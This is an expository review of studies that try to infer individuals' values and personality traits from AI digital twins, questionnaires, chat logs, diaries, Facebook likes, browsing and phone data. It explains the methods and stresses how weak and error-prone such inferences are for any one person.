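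The twins' answers also varied less than the real people's answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins' answers were closer to those of the demographic twins than to those of the real people.

The twins were less accurate for people with less education or lower incomes, and for people whose political views or religious attendance were far from the middle. This may be partly because some groups answer less consistently. In Park and colleagues' study, the education and income gaps for twins with both sources were no larger than the gaps in how consistently those groups repeated their own answers. But the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points when the twins had more information. A devout person's twin may therefore need extra checking, particularly if the aim is to find out how much tradition matters to that person.

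The correlations also varied by subject, and were lower for political outcomes and for questions where one answer would make a person look good. On the latter, the twins tended to give the more respectable answer. For instance, their answers showed more trust in other people, and more willingness to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare, than their human counterparts' answers did. An AI that relied on such a twin would overestimate how much many people care about the welfare of others.

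*Science Advances* published the study in 2026. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors' of the people* carries the publisher's news release. It gives the same number of studies, outcomes and participants, and also reports that the twins were only slightly more accurate than a generic persona.

Park's twins scored much higher, but the scores aren't comparable because Park and colleagues counted only exact matches on the survey, where random guessing gets 35%. Park and colleagues also used a newer model. Peng and colleagues tried several other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but did not have Claude Opus 5.5. No set-up they tried got the average correlation above 0.232.

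How closely the record relates to the new question probably matters more. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built twins of 500 people from a German household survey and tested them on 183 other questions from the same survey. Using freely downloadable models, they reached a correlation across people of 0.59, three times that of Peng and colleagues. Their accuracy on the same closeness measure was similar, at 0.788. The gains flattened as they added less informative answers. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) separates how much of a twin's accuracy comes from average answers and how much is about the individual. It points out that Kinzinger and Hartmann had no item-mean baseline.

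The Dutch panel study *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* tested a larger gap between the answers the twins were given and the answers they had to predict. In one test, the twins had people's answers to one-off surveys on particular topics and had to predict the same people's later answers to the panel's regular questionnaires on subjects such as health, work, politics and religion. GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of the answers with no personal information, 50.7% with background facts, and 53.1% with a summary of the person's earlier answers plus the most relevant of those answers. The twins did best on people with common patterns of answers and worst on people with rare ones.

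This pattern matters for inferring values because a value is meant to hold across situations. If a twin had inferred Ana's values, it should be able to apply them to subjects she has never mentioned. The steep drop suggests that twins mostly rely on answers to similar questions. This evidence is not conclusive, though, because many outcomes in the 19 studies, such as how much people know about hidden fees, have little to do with values.

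### Predicting answers to the World Values Survey

Jiang and colleagues tested prediction on questions that are closer to values. Their data set, IndieValueCatalog, contains sentences such as "family is important in my life", which are based on the answers of about 93,000 people from over 70 countries to 253 questions from the World Values Survey. A model reads up to 200 of one person's sentences and then predicts which sentence that person would choose for each of 39 other questions. In the easier version, the options for a question about life satisfaction are "satisfied" and "dissatisfied". In the finer version, the options also distinguish how satisfied the person is.

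| Method | Easier version | Finer version |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.4% | 27.9% |
| GPT-4o, no information | 54.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4o, demographics only | 60.3% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o, 200 statements | 63.5% | 35.6% |
| Most common answer worldwide | 65.0% | 48.7% |
| Most common answer among the most similar people | 73.7% | 59.5% |
| Small model trained on this survey, 200 statements | 74.7% | 60.6% |

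On the easier version, the leading models of 2024 scored between 55% and 65%, so GPT-4o was not the only one that failed to do better than guessing the most common answer. On the finer version, GPT-4o did worse when given 200 statements than when given only demographics.

The bottom two rows show that the statements did contain information about the person. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that scored 54.3% without training, rose to 74.7% after learning from other people's answers to the same questions. Some of that gain came from learning which answers are common. But trained models that read a person's statements did about six points better than trained models that read only demographics, and ten points better than always guessing the most common answer. The original models apparently failed because they didn't know how people answer this survey.

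Later results on this point are mixed. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared four language models with a simple demographic predictor. The models were 14 to 22 points worse on the World Values Survey, and the best one only tied with the predictor on the General Social Survey. But in Park and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 5.5 with the interview and survey answers scored 72.8%, about the same as the 72.6% for a statistical model trained on other participants' answers to the questions being predicted. A strong model with a detailed record of a person may no longer need training on other people's answers, at least for Americans.

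Even 74.7% overstates how well a model can predict someone's values. Some of the 253 questions measure feelings, such as satisfaction with life, or beliefs, such as whether there is life after death, although Jiang and colleagues describe them all as expressing values. Happiness was among the easier subjects to predict, while economic values and the measure based on which goals people choose for their country were among the harder ones. The scores also can't be compared with how consistently people repeat their own answers, because the World Values Survey questions new people in each round and doesn't retest them.

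A model can also score high on a group because its members are alike. The untrained Llama model did best on people from Oceania. All of them came from New Zealand, and their answers clustered on the same options more than answers from other continents did. Testing on people whose values differ helps guard against this. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* collected Portrait Values Questionnaire scores from 959 US adults. Many of the profiles were similar, so the researchers kept 152 that were as different from each other as possible.

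Not every test measures prediction. *ExpertIVS* (2026) builds a profile of a person from their World Values Survey answers. One of its tests measures how well a model with that profile can fill in the questionnaire again, which shows whether the profile has kept the person's answers. The study separately tests how well the model predicts answers that weren't used to build the profile.

### Limits of values questionnaires

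Even if an AI could predict all of someone's answers to the Portrait Values Questionnaire, its predictions would still have any flaws in how the questionnaire measures values.

One problem is that people want to look good. Say Dev cares equally about helping his friends and being wealthy, and would honestly rate both 4, which is also his average over all items. To look better, he marks helping 5 and wealth 3. His average stays at 4, so the usual step of subtracting it from each rating gives +1 and −1 instead of 0 and 0. The subtraction corrects for a habit of marking everything high or low, but not for a habit of marking admirable things high and the others low. A twin that predicts Dev's marks perfectly will reproduce this distortion, and the twins of Peng and colleagues tended to make the answers somewhat more socially desirable still.

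People also use the scale differently, and subtracting each person's average rating corrects only part of this. Suppose Ana rates three values 6, 4 and 2, and Ben rates them 5, 4 and 3. After the subtraction, Ana's scores are +2, 0 and −2, and Ben's are +1, 0 and −1. Ana may hold stronger priorities, or she may just tend to choose extreme ratings. Since her ratings fit both explanations, it is safer to judge an inference by whether it gets the order of a person's values right than by how close it comes to each score.

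Scoring a model on the raw marks can also mislead. If Chloe marks almost everything 5 or 6, a model can match many of her answers by predicting marks in that range, without identifying any of her priorities. Subtracting her average from both her marks and the model's predictions removes this advantage. But the adjusted scores show only how important a value is to her compared with her other values. Suppose Chloe has a child and starts to care more about security. Her adjusted scores for the other values will fall, even if she cares about them as much as she did before. An AI that compares her adjusted scores from before and after might wrongly report that she has lost interest in adventure.

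The link between values and everyday behaviour is also often weak. Someone can care deeply about the natural environment and still drive to work because there is no bus. Most days offer few occasions to act on a given value, and when they do, habit, money and the presence of other people also affect what the person does. The portraits cover each value separately and in general terms, so they leave out what happens when two values conflict in a particular case. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own data, noting that static, abstract survey questions lack the complexity of real interactions.

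Because questionnaire scores are only weakly linked to behaviour, they are a poor basis for acting on someone's behalf, though they may still accurately reflect what the person cares about. If Dev scores +0.6 on benevolence and +0.4 on achievement, an assistant shouldn't conclude that he would turn down a promotion to stay near his mother. The difference is small, the scores are rough, and the questionnaire didn't cover such a choice.

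If Dev once turned down a promotion, an interviewer can ask what he gave up, what he thought about at the time and whether he would do it again. He may make the decision sound simpler than it was, for example by leaving out that he also disliked the new boss. But his account gives an AI a real choice and the reasons he gives for it, and his mother or an old colleague may be able to confirm the story.

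## Using diaries, messages and chatbot conversations

People write diaries and messages for their own purposes, without anyone steering them, so these records may lack the information needed to infer their values. If Dev turned down a promotion, an interviewer can ask him why, but his old messages contain the reason only if he told someone at the time. However, people write diaries and messages close to the events, often before settling on one account of them, and many people already have years of this material.

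### From text to scores

To check such text against a questionnaire, an AI first has to turn it into numbers. Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Value Faces*, describe a system that does this with chats exported from WhatsApp, Slack and similar apps. The procedure is roughly:

1. Cut the chat into conversations, starting a new one after any gap of more than two hours. (In pilot tests, gaps under one hour broke single conversations into scraps, and gaps over four hours merged unrelated ones.)
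2. Have a language model rate how the person comes across in each conversation on each of the ten Schwartz values, from 1 (shows the opposite of the value) to 5 (shows it strongly). The model reads the other people's messages for context but rates only this person.
3. Let the model answer "no data" if the conversation contains no evidence for or against a value.
4. Have the model also estimate, from 0 to 100, how revealing the whole conversation is ("insight") and how clearly it shows each value ("confidence").
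5. Average the ratings for each value, leaving out "no data" and giving each rating this weight:

weight = (0.2 + 0.8 × insight/100) × confidence/100

All else equal, the most revealing conversation therefore counts five times as much as the least revealing one. Here is an invented example for universalism in Ana's chats with her sister.

| Conversation | Rating | Insight | Confidence | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
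| Whether to fly to a cousin's wedding | 5 | 90 | 80 | 0.74 |
| A joke about recycling | 2 | 20 | 50 | 0.18 |
| Who will bring the cake | no data | 10 | | |

The weighted average is 4.4, compared with 3.5 if both ratings counted equally.

The "no data" option matters more than the weights. When Koo and colleagues left it out in pilot tests, models gave low ratings to values that hadn't come up. These low ratings would add up, because most conversations are about everyday things like cake. Suppose the model had rated the cake conversation 1, with a confidence of 60. Ana's average would fall to 3.9. Ten conversations like that would bring it down to 2.2, and she would seem not to care about nature or strangers.

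A weakness of the weights is that they come from the same model as the ratings, and a model that misreads a conversation may well be confident in its reading.

Other researchers divide the text and average the scores differently. Peters and Matz (2024), in *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, gave the model 20 Facebook updates at a time and had it rate each batch three times. Some studies average the scores of several different models, which reduces random error but not mistakes that all the models make.

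### What ordinary text reveals about traits

Most of the evidence is about personality traits, which are only weak evidence of values, but these studies still show how much everyday writing and speech reveal about a person. Peters and Matz used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the Big Five traits of 1,000 Facebook users from 200 updates each. The ratings had an average correlation of 0.29 with the users' Big Five scores, and for most traits they were nearly as accurate with far fewer updates.

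Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, used newer models and more personal material. Of just over 160 participants, some recorded short daily video diaries and others said whatever was on their minds. Seven language models read the transcripts and answered personality questions as each person would. The average across models agreed with people's own ratings better than the individual models did, and the scores also predicted daily behaviour and mental health.

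Wright and colleagues say that this agreement matches or exceeds what earlier research found between people's ratings of themselves and other people's ratings of them. The University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell* suggests from this that AI may understand people better than their family and friends do. As the university also acknowledges, the study didn't test that; no friend or relative rated the participants. Peters and Matz did compare the models with friends directly, but only for 68 people. Ratings by Facebook friends correlated with the users' own at 0.30 on average, about the same as the models' ratings did in the full sample. The friends' ratings came from only a ten-item questionnaire, which probably made them less accurate.

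In both comparisons, accuracy means agreement with what people say about themselves. This favours a model that reads the person's own words, because it picks up their self-image along with their personality. A friend who has noticed something the person won't admit gets a lower score for it.

*Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* (Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of symptoms. For two or three weeks, 108 adults spent about a minute a day describing the day's most significant event, including how they behaved and felt. Their descriptions came to roughly 1,800 words per person. Six models rated each diary from 0 to 100 on five kinds of problem, including negative emotion, withdrawal and hostility, and the researchers averaged the six ratings. Participants also rated themselves every day on an 81-item questionnaire.

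Across people, the models' ratings correlated with these self-ratings at 0.42 on average. The models also tracked each person's ups and downs to some extent, as changes in their ratings correlated with changes in the self-ratings at 0.28 on average. But when Ringwald and colleagues compared the models' ratings with a questionnaire from the start of the study, the correlation across people was only 0.28. Perhaps the diaries were better evidence of how someone's fortnight had gone than of what they are generally like. That would be a problem for inferring values, which are supposed to last longer.

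More text doesn't guarantee a better result. In *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 mini interview transcripts from 518 people, averaging almost 3,000 words each, and asked it for Big Five scores. Those scores correlated with self-ratings at between −0.09 and 0.16, too weakly to be of much use.

There are several possible reasons. GPT-5 mini is a small model, and the personality questionnaire had only two items per trait. Zhu and colleagues asked for the trait scores directly, whereas Wright and colleagues had the models answer personality questions as if they were the person. Many of the interview questions were about a particular experience, such as working as a firefighter, so the answers may reveal more about a person's circumstances than their character.

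The transcripts contained usable information. After training on 80% of the participants, GPT-4.1 mini reached correlations of about 0.7 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness on the rest, though it still failed on openness. Some of this accuracy may reflect differences between groups rather than individuals. The participants came from five earlier studies, of firefighters, patients with multiple sclerosis, students and others, and each used its own questions. A trained model could learn to recognise the group and predict its typical scores.

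Newer models have not done much better. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, November 2026) tested frontier models on five collections of text by people who had also rated their own traits, moods or symptoms. On average, the models' scores correlated with those ratings at between 0.32 and 0.35. Chiron, a model the researchers trained for this purpose, reached 0.39, which accounts for only about 15% of the differences between people. The frontier models also made people look too similar, and their scores changed when irrelevant text was added or the evidence was reordered. Anyone using such a model can check for the effect of order by shuffling the entries and scoring them again.

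### When people write about their values

There is less evidence for values. In *Values in Words*, Boyd, Wilson and colleagues (2015) asked 767 people to write for at least six minutes about the values that guide their lives, and for another six about everything they had done in the past week. The participants also filled in the Schwartz Value Survey, an older questionnaire in which people rate 57 values directly.

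Language models could not yet analyze the essays, so the researchers counted words. Their software grouped words that tend to occur together into themes. It found 16 themes, such as religion, empathy and work, in the essays on values, and 27 in the essays on the past week. A person's score for a theme was the share of their words that belonged to it.

The themes matched the questionnaire poorly. People who used many religious words did tend to score high on tradition, but how much people wrote about work explained less than 1% of the differences in any of the ten values, including achievement. Boyd and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire misses much of what people care about. They may be right, but counting words also misses a lot. For example, "I work hard" and "I work so that I can afford to sail" get the same score for "work".

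They also argue that people's own words predict behaviour better than the questionnaire does. The themes in the values essays were linked to 14 of the 27 themes in the essays about the past week, while the questionnaire scores were linked to only 6. But the comparison favours the essays, because both sets of themes are word counts from the same person's writing. Someone who likes to write about their children will do so in both essays, whatever they did that week. The 16 themes in the values essays also had more chances of a link than the questionnaire's ten values. In the study's favour, participants' answers to a closed questionnaire about recent behaviour closely matched their essays, though those answers were also self-reported.

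The links with the questionnaire were weaker still on Facebook, where people weren't listing their values. The researchers had status updates from more than 130,000 users, 1,260 of whom had taken the Schwartz Value Survey. An AI reading someone's messages has the same problem, because the person wasn't writing to describe their values.

### A month of chatting with a bot

In a study by Yun and colleagues, a language model filled in the Portrait Values Questionnaire from a month of chats, which is closer to what a chatbot company could do today. The 20 participants, aged 20 to 29, chatted with a bot named Day, which was told to act like a good friend and bring up new topics. They sent it about 159 messages each, on subjects such as work, food, games and family.

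Later, the participants saw two unlabelled charts of their values, one based on their own questionnaire answers and the other on the model's. Fifteen of the 20 chose the chart from their own answers as the better picture. Of the five who preferred the model's, at least one had misread some of the questions, and another said she tends to pick answers in the middle. The participants chose before they read the model's reasoning, which later persuaded some of them. Their choices show only that most people recognised the way they had described themselves.

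The model's answer was exactly right for 30% of the items and within one point on the six-point scale for 64%.

| Value | Within one point | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Humility | 59% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 79% | 0.41 |
| Protecting nature | 70% | 0.26 |
| Tradition | 54% | 0.15 |
| Wealth | 49% | 0.11 |
| Security of society | 54% | 0.08 |
| Independent thought | 75% | 0.01 |

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance. It is 1 if the two sets of answers are identical and 0 if they agree only as much as expected from how often each answer occurs. For independent thought, the model came within a point three times out of four but did no better than chance, probably because almost everybody in this young, educated group rated it highly. For humility, the model's answers were further off but did distinguish between people.

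The model's explanations show where some of the errors came from. One man rated the security of his country 5 out of 6. The model gave it 2 and explained that he didn't think about it, but the subject just hadn't come up. Another participant rated caring for nature 6. The model gave that 2, although he had talked about meditation, which he closely connects with nature. A third had mentioned eating a cheap but good kebab, and the model cited this as evidence that he didn't care about being wealthy.

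The first two are examples of the mistake that the "no data" option is meant to prevent. A questionnaire has no such option, so a model that has to fill in every item must give a number even for topics the person never mentioned. This may also help explain why the predictions were too low on tradition and too high on self-direction. Only 6% of the topics in the chats were about culture, and 23% were about people. Someone who tells a friend about their week describes their decisions, but has little reason to mention customs they follow without thinking.

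Silence is hard to interpret because people leave things out for opposite reasons. Ben may never mention religion because it means nothing to him, while Chloe may never mention it because everyone she writes to shares her faith. Counting mentions can't distinguish between them. It would help to know whether the subject had reason to come up. If Chloe's friends spend an evening planning a trip for Easter Sunday and she doesn't object, her silence is some evidence that religion matters little to her. It is almost no evidence of that if nobody has ever suggested anything that conflicts with her faith.

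A chatbot also influences what people write. In one conversation, the chatbot Day told a participant that they had become so good at reading what others want that they had lost touch with their own preferences. If someone politely agrees with a remark like that, the log contains a striking self-description that the bot wrote. It should be labeled as the bot's, like the machine-written entries in the personal archives that Alpay and Alpay discuss. One participant teased Day to see how it would react, and the model inferred from this that he wanted power over people.

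Yun and colleagues also had a language model answer questions on each participant's behalf, for example about what the rich owe to society. Participants rated how much the answers sounded like them, from 0 to 100%. Answers based on the chat logs scored 77%, those based only on the person's questionnaire scores 73%, and those based on random values 51%. The chat logs' small lead may come from style, since many participants commented on tone and the rating deliberately combined how an answer sounded with what it said. So we can't tell from these ratings whether a month of chat reveals more about someone's values than the questionnaire's 57 questions do.

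### Who was going to read it

Yun and colleagues' participants all wrote to the same reader, while Koo and colleagues studied what happens when the reader changes. Their 18 participants, mostly students, uploaded 79 chat logs with friends, relatives, colleagues and groups, and the system made a separate profile of the values expressed in each log.

To test whether the profiles differed, the researchers held back some conversations and had a program guess which chat each came from, using only the ten value ratings. The program was right 37% of the time, compared with 23% for random guessing. So the values people express vary with the relationship, though the overlap is large.

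Before seeing any results, participants also answered up to ten questions such as whether they showed more achievement towards one person than towards another. Excluding neutral answers, they agreed with the system about the direction of the difference 71% of the time. This is encouraging, but the system had picked questions about the differences it found largest, so it would presumably have done worse on a random selection.

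The participants' explanations are at least as useful as the scores, because they show that a profile can reflect a role or a topic as much as a person. One man had uploaded chats from two group projects, and he scored higher on power and lower on benevolence in the one he led. Another participant scored high on achievement in a group devoted to finishing video games as fast as possible, where there was little else to talk about.

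If an AI pools everything into one profile, the result depends on which chats are in the archive. Someone who uses Slack at work but phones their family will look ambitious and unattached, because the archive leaves out the calls. One participant in the study texted his friends but called his father about anything important. Keeping a separate profile for each relationship and comparing them is better. Another participant took the values that varied across relationships as a description of how she treats different people, and the ones that stayed the same as a description of herself.

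It is reasonable to read a value that stays constant across Ana's chats as her own, but a value can also look constant because the model attributes it to everyone. If a model rates most people high on self-direction, it will rate Ana high on it with her boss, her mother and her landlord. To rule this out, one would have to show that Ana's score is both steady across her chats and unusual compared with the scores the same model gives other people.

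A person can also hold a value without expressing it everywhere. Another participant said that he cared about achievement far more than his chats suggested. Koo and colleagues therefore call the profiles *demonstrated values*, meaning the values a person expresses in one relationship, and don't treat any of them as an estimate of what the person values in general. The term is useful for any inference from messages because it describes what the evidence supports without assuming anything about the rest of the person's life.

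### What people choose to write down

People leave things out even when they have only one reader. In Ringwald and colleagues' study, the hostility that the models found in the diaries was milder than what people reported in the daily questionnaire. For instance, it was less closely related to narcissism and impulsiveness. The researchers think that people don't volunteer such things when they talk about their day but will admit to them if asked. A model given only the diaries will make people seem nicer than their questionnaire answers do.

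People also choose which records to hand over. In pilot tests of *Value Faces*, several people held back conversations they considered too sensitive, even though the researchers had promised to delete the text. These may be the conversations in which people say what matters most to them.

Adding more text of the same kind won't fix this. A thousand more messages about work make an AI more certain of how Ben talks about work. The weighted average has a margin of error, which shrinks as conversations accumulate. But the margin reflects only the variation among conversations in the archive, which leaves out those that took place on the phone.

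### Readers disagree about what a text expresses

One participant in Boyd and colleagues' study wrote about trying to work hard and earn money honestly to live a healthy and normal life. The hard work could express achievement. The honest means and the aim of a normal life could also express security or conformity. On the participant's questionnaire, achievement ranked in the middle of their priorities, and security and conformity ranked somewhat lower.

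Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values?*, measured how much readers disagree about which values a post expresses. After a short training and a test, 1,079 Americans rated how strongly posts from X expressed each of the 19 narrower Schwartz values. For one post about invisible disabilities, everyone saw concern for equality and nobody saw tradition, but they disagreed on whether it expressed humility.

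The average correlation between two readers' ratings of the same post was only 0.20. The researchers stress that this measure is harsh, because most posts express few values, so most ratings are 0 and one small difference can change the whole ranking. Even so, 0.20 is low for people who had just learned the definitions. GPT-4o without special training agreed with individual readers even less, at 0.17.

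Some of the disagreement comes from the readers' own values. For eight of the 19 values, including achievement, stimulation and both kinds of security, how strongly a reader held the value helped predict whether they saw it in a post. When Dev reads Ana's messages, he may find more achievement in them than is there if he cares about achievement himself.

A version of GPT-4o trained on posts that readers had largely agreed about did better, reaching 0.29, and adding each reader's answers to 25 calibration questions raised this to 0.33. However, those answers only help the model predict how a particular reader will see a post, so it could predict Dev's reading of Ana's messages perfectly and still be wrong about Ana's values.

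These readers judged strangers' posts, and nobody asked the writers what they valued. Someone who knows the writer has more information to use. In Koo and colleagues' study, one participant rejected a low score for universalism in his chats with his mother because the model had taken a joke literally. Another said that he and a close friend show affection by teasing, so becoming more polite would be a bad sign. Larger models than the one in that study would probably recognize more of the jokes, but they would still lack any shared history that isn't in the text.

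Since readers disagree this much, an AI that infers a value should show the passages it relied on and what else they could mean. If two models or two people read the passages differently, the disagreement is worth reporting, and averaging their readings would hide it.

### Do private diaries avoid these problems?

A private diary mostly avoids the pressure to please readers such as a boss or a friend. But people who record diaries for a study, as Wright's and Ringwald's participants did, know that researchers will receive them. Even someone who keeps a diary secret may write it to win the good opinion of their older self.

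Diaries are likely to leave out a person's reasons more often than messages do, because a diarist has nobody to convince. When Ana's sister suggests a cheap flight, Ana has to say why she'd rather not fly. In her diary, she may just note that she took the train.

Diarists also choose what to write about, and many use a diary to work through whatever is going wrong. If Chloe is worried about her job, she may write fifty pages about it and only two lines about a happy friendship that she would never give up. The number of pages then reflects how much something troubles her better than how much it matters to her. Readers have less room to disagree about an entry that gives the writer's reasons, but an entry without them is as ambiguous as any post.

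This research hasn't established whether diaries reveal values better than messages do. Wright and colleagues compared diaries with traits, and Ringwald and colleagues compared them with symptoms. The people in Boyd's study were asked to write about their values, and Yun's participants were talking to a bot. None of these studies compares diaries with a measure of the writer's values. The collection behind Chiron has records from more than 288,000 people, but it doesn't allow that comparison either. Its human writing comes with scores for traits, moods and symptoms, while its data on Schwartz values consists of synthetic text and questionnaire answers. A first test would be fairly easy, since Ringwald's participants could have filled in the Portrait Values Questionnaire as well.

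Until someone runs such a test, a benevolence score computed from a diary deserves little trust. Diaries are more useful for finding particular decisions. An AI can search years of entries for times the writer gave something up, quote what they wrote then, and list the values that might explain it, marking the rest as unknown. Dev now says he turned down the promotion to stay near his mother. If his diary from that week mentions her on every page, that supports his account. If it's mostly about how much he disliked the new boss, someone should ask him about that.

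## Using likes, browsing histories and phone logs

People who don't keep a diary still leave logs of what they do. Facebook stores the pages they like, their browser stores the sites they visit, and their phone stores their calls, app use and movements. For more than a decade, researchers have used such logs to score individuals, mostly on personality traits and mostly by the same method.

### From a table of likes to a trait score

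In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) studied 58,466 American Facebook users, who had liked an average of 170 pages each. They began with a table that had a row for each user and a column for each of 55,814 pages, with a 1 where the user had liked the page and a 0 otherwise.

Almost all the cells in such a table are 0, and two people who love jazz may not have a single page in common. So the next step is to compress it. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, finds patterns of pages that tend to attract the same people. Kosinski and colleagues used it to replace the 55,814 columns with 100 new ones, each showing how strongly a person's likes follow one pattern. A regression then gives every new column a weight:

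predicted openness = a + b₁c₁ + b₂c₂ + … + b₁₀₀c₁₀₀

The *c*s are the person's positions on the 100 columns. The computer chooses *a* and the *b*s so that the predictions are as close as possible to people's questionnaire scores. To test the formula, the researchers fitted it on nine tenths of the users, predicted the scores of the remaining tenth, and repeated this until every user had been in the test group once. The same method works for a table of websites or apps.

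The formula only requires that people with similar likes have similar scores. For example, liking curly fries was among the best predictors of high intelligence, for no obvious reason. So these predictions don't come with reasons that anyone could check with the person.

For either-or attributes, Kosinski and colleagues reported the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). For gender, this is how often the model rates a randomly chosen woman as more likely to be female than a randomly chosen man. Chance is 50%. Predictions from likes scored 93% for gender and 85% for distinguishing Democrats from Republicans.

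Personality traits were harder to predict from likes. The predictions correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion, and no more than 0.30 for the other three traits. Kosinski and colleagues called likes roughly as informative about openness as the test itself, because people's openness scores on two occasions correlated at only 0.50. But that correlation between occasions was low partly because the questionnaire had just 20 items for all five traits. Even exact knowledge of everyone's openness would correlate at about 0.71 (the square root of 0.50) with scores from a single sitting of such a test, so predictions from likes had more room to improve than the comparison suggests.

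### Likes against friends and spouses

Two years later, Youyou and colleagues (2015), in *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, compared predictions from likes with human judgments. The 86,220 volunteers completed a 100-item personality questionnaire. Predictions from likes correlated with their self-ratings at 0.56, and ratings by their Facebook friends at 0.49. According to the University of Cambridge's *Facebook's Infection*, the computer needed 10 likes to judge personality more accurately than a work colleague, 70 for a friend or housemate, 150 for a parent or sibling, and 300 for a spouse, so the returns from additional likes diminish quickly. The average user had about 227 likes.

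The comparison gave the computer an advantage, because it had learned from thousands of people how likes relate to self-ratings. The friends had no such training and filled in only ten items. As with the models based on Facebook updates, accuracy meant agreement with self-ratings.

Youyou and colleagues partly answered this by showing that the computer's trait scores also predicted outcomes such as drug use, political attitudes and physical health better than the human judges' scores did. For some outcomes they even beat the self-ratings. This is stronger evidence, though part of it may be circular. Suppose Democrats tend to score higher on openness. The formula will then raise the openness score of anyone who likes Barack Obama's page, and that score will predict voting well because it partly reflects the person's politics.

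Later reviews are less favorable to computers. *Digital data and personality* (2024) pooled 42 studies of computer prediction and found an average correlation with self-ratings of 0.30. In 30 other samples, the average correlations for human judges ranged from 0.38 for neuroticism to 0.57 for openness. The two sets of studies involved different people and methods, so this isn't a direct comparison either, but it is a good reason not to treat the 2015 result as generally true. For social media alone, *Predicting the Big 5 personality traits from digital footprints on social media* (Azucar, Marengo and Settanni, 2018) found correlations from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. Even Chiron, the 2026 model that Ye and colleagues trained to read people's writing, stayed within this range.

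### Calls, apps and movements

People can see each other's likes, so they partly choose them to make an impression. In *Authentic self-expression on social media is associated with greater subjective well-being*, Bailey, Matz and colleagues (2020) treat the gap between someone's self-rated personality and the one predicted from their Facebook activity as a measure of how far they idealise themselves online. Much of that gap must be ordinary prediction error, given how imperfectly the predictions correlate with self-ratings. Phone logs are less affected by self-presentation, because hardly anyone makes calls to impress whoever reads the log.

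Phone data are not more revealing, however. *Predicting Big Five personality traits from smartphone data* (Marengo, Elhai and Montag, 2023) combined 21 studies of app use, call and text logs, and sensors such as GPS. Extraversion correlated with the phone data at 0.35, and the other four traits at 0.23 to 0.25. These figures are probably too high, because the paper included only published studies and used the best-performing model from each, or the strongest single correlation if a study had no model. Extraversion was easier to predict from calls and texts than from other phone data, which makes sense, since much of extraversion is talking to people.

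More years of data don't obviously help. In *Examining the Postdictive Validity of Self-Report Big Five Personality Traits*, Marengo and Settanni (2024) sorted ten years of likes by 601 Italian users into 20 topics. No topic had an average correlation above 0.15 with any trait. Combining topics would predict traits better than any single topic does, but no topic's correlation with agreeableness reached even 0.10. That matters here because agreeableness is the trait most closely tied to a value, benevolence. The correlations may be weak partly because the questionnaire had only two items per trait.

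They found that more conscientious people had liked slightly fewer pages of charities and political organisations. This doesn't show that they cared less about causes, because they liked fewer pages on every topic. The count mostly reflects how readily someone likes pages. The share of a person's likes that goes to charities is a better measure, much as researchers subtract a person's average rating when scoring a values questionnaire.

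### What a correlation of 0.4 means for one person

Most of these studies achieve a correlation of about 0.4 at best. Squaring it gives 0.16, so the predictions account for 16% of the differences between people.

Suppose a model with this accuracy predicts that Ben is more extraverted than average. If both the predictions and the real scores follow a bell curve, the chance that he really is above average is

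1/2 + arcsin(0.4)/π ≈ 0.63

Out of 100 people with the same prediction, 63 are above average and 37 are below. A coin would get 50 right.

More extreme predictions are more reliable, but only to a limited degree. Among the tenth of people with the highest predicted scores, about 77% are really above average. If Ben's predicted score is higher than 84% of other people's, the best estimate is that his real score is higher than about 66% of theirs, because estimates from a weak predictor should be closer to the average. For 95% of people with his predicted score, the real score falls between the 8th and 99th percentiles, which rules out little except that Ben is very introverted.

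The table below shows the same calculation for other correlations. The last column is the AUROC for telling someone in the upper half from someone in the lower half.

| Correlation | Differences explained | Really above average when predicted to be | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 5% | 57% | 60% |
| 0.30 | 9% | 60% | 64% |
| 0.40 | 16% | 63% | 68% |
| 0.56 | 31% | 69% | 76% |

Even at the correlation of 0.56 that Youyou and colleagues reported, the model puts about three people in ten on the wrong side of the average. An advertiser can tolerate such errors. If it shows a nightclub advert to a hundred thousand people, being right 63% of the time instead of 50% may pay for the campaign, and the mistakes cost little. An assistant that acts for Ben needs to be right about him, because he gains nothing when the model is right about other people.

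### Predicting values from browsing and Facebook profiles

Kalimeri, Beiró and colleagues (2017) applied a similar method to values in *Predicting Demographics, Moral Foundations, and Human Values from Digital Behaviours*. They recruited 7,633 US adults who filled in the Portrait Values Questionnaire and let the researchers log their browsing or phone use for a month. The table recorded how often each person used each website or app. Instead of a regression, the researchers used a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees. For each value, they split people at the median into high and low scorers.

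| What the model had to tell apart | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Women and men | 90% |
| People under and over 49 | 86% |
| Higher and lower income | 70% |
| Democrats and Republicans | 70% |
| High and low on conservation (security, conformity, tradition) | 63% |
| High and low on universalism | 62% |
| High and low on a Schwartz value, on average | about 60% |

Given one person from the half who care more about a value and one from the half who care less, the model ranks them correctly six times out of ten. By the conversion above, this corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.22. A prediction that Ana is above average on universalism would therefore have about a 40% chance of being wrong.

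Some of that small success may come from Ana's age and gender, which the same logs reveal. If older people in the sample put more weight on tradition, a model that recognises a 70-year-old from her apps will predict how much she values tradition better than chance, without having learned anything else about her. To show that browsing reveals something about the individual, a model has to predict values better than age and gender alone do.

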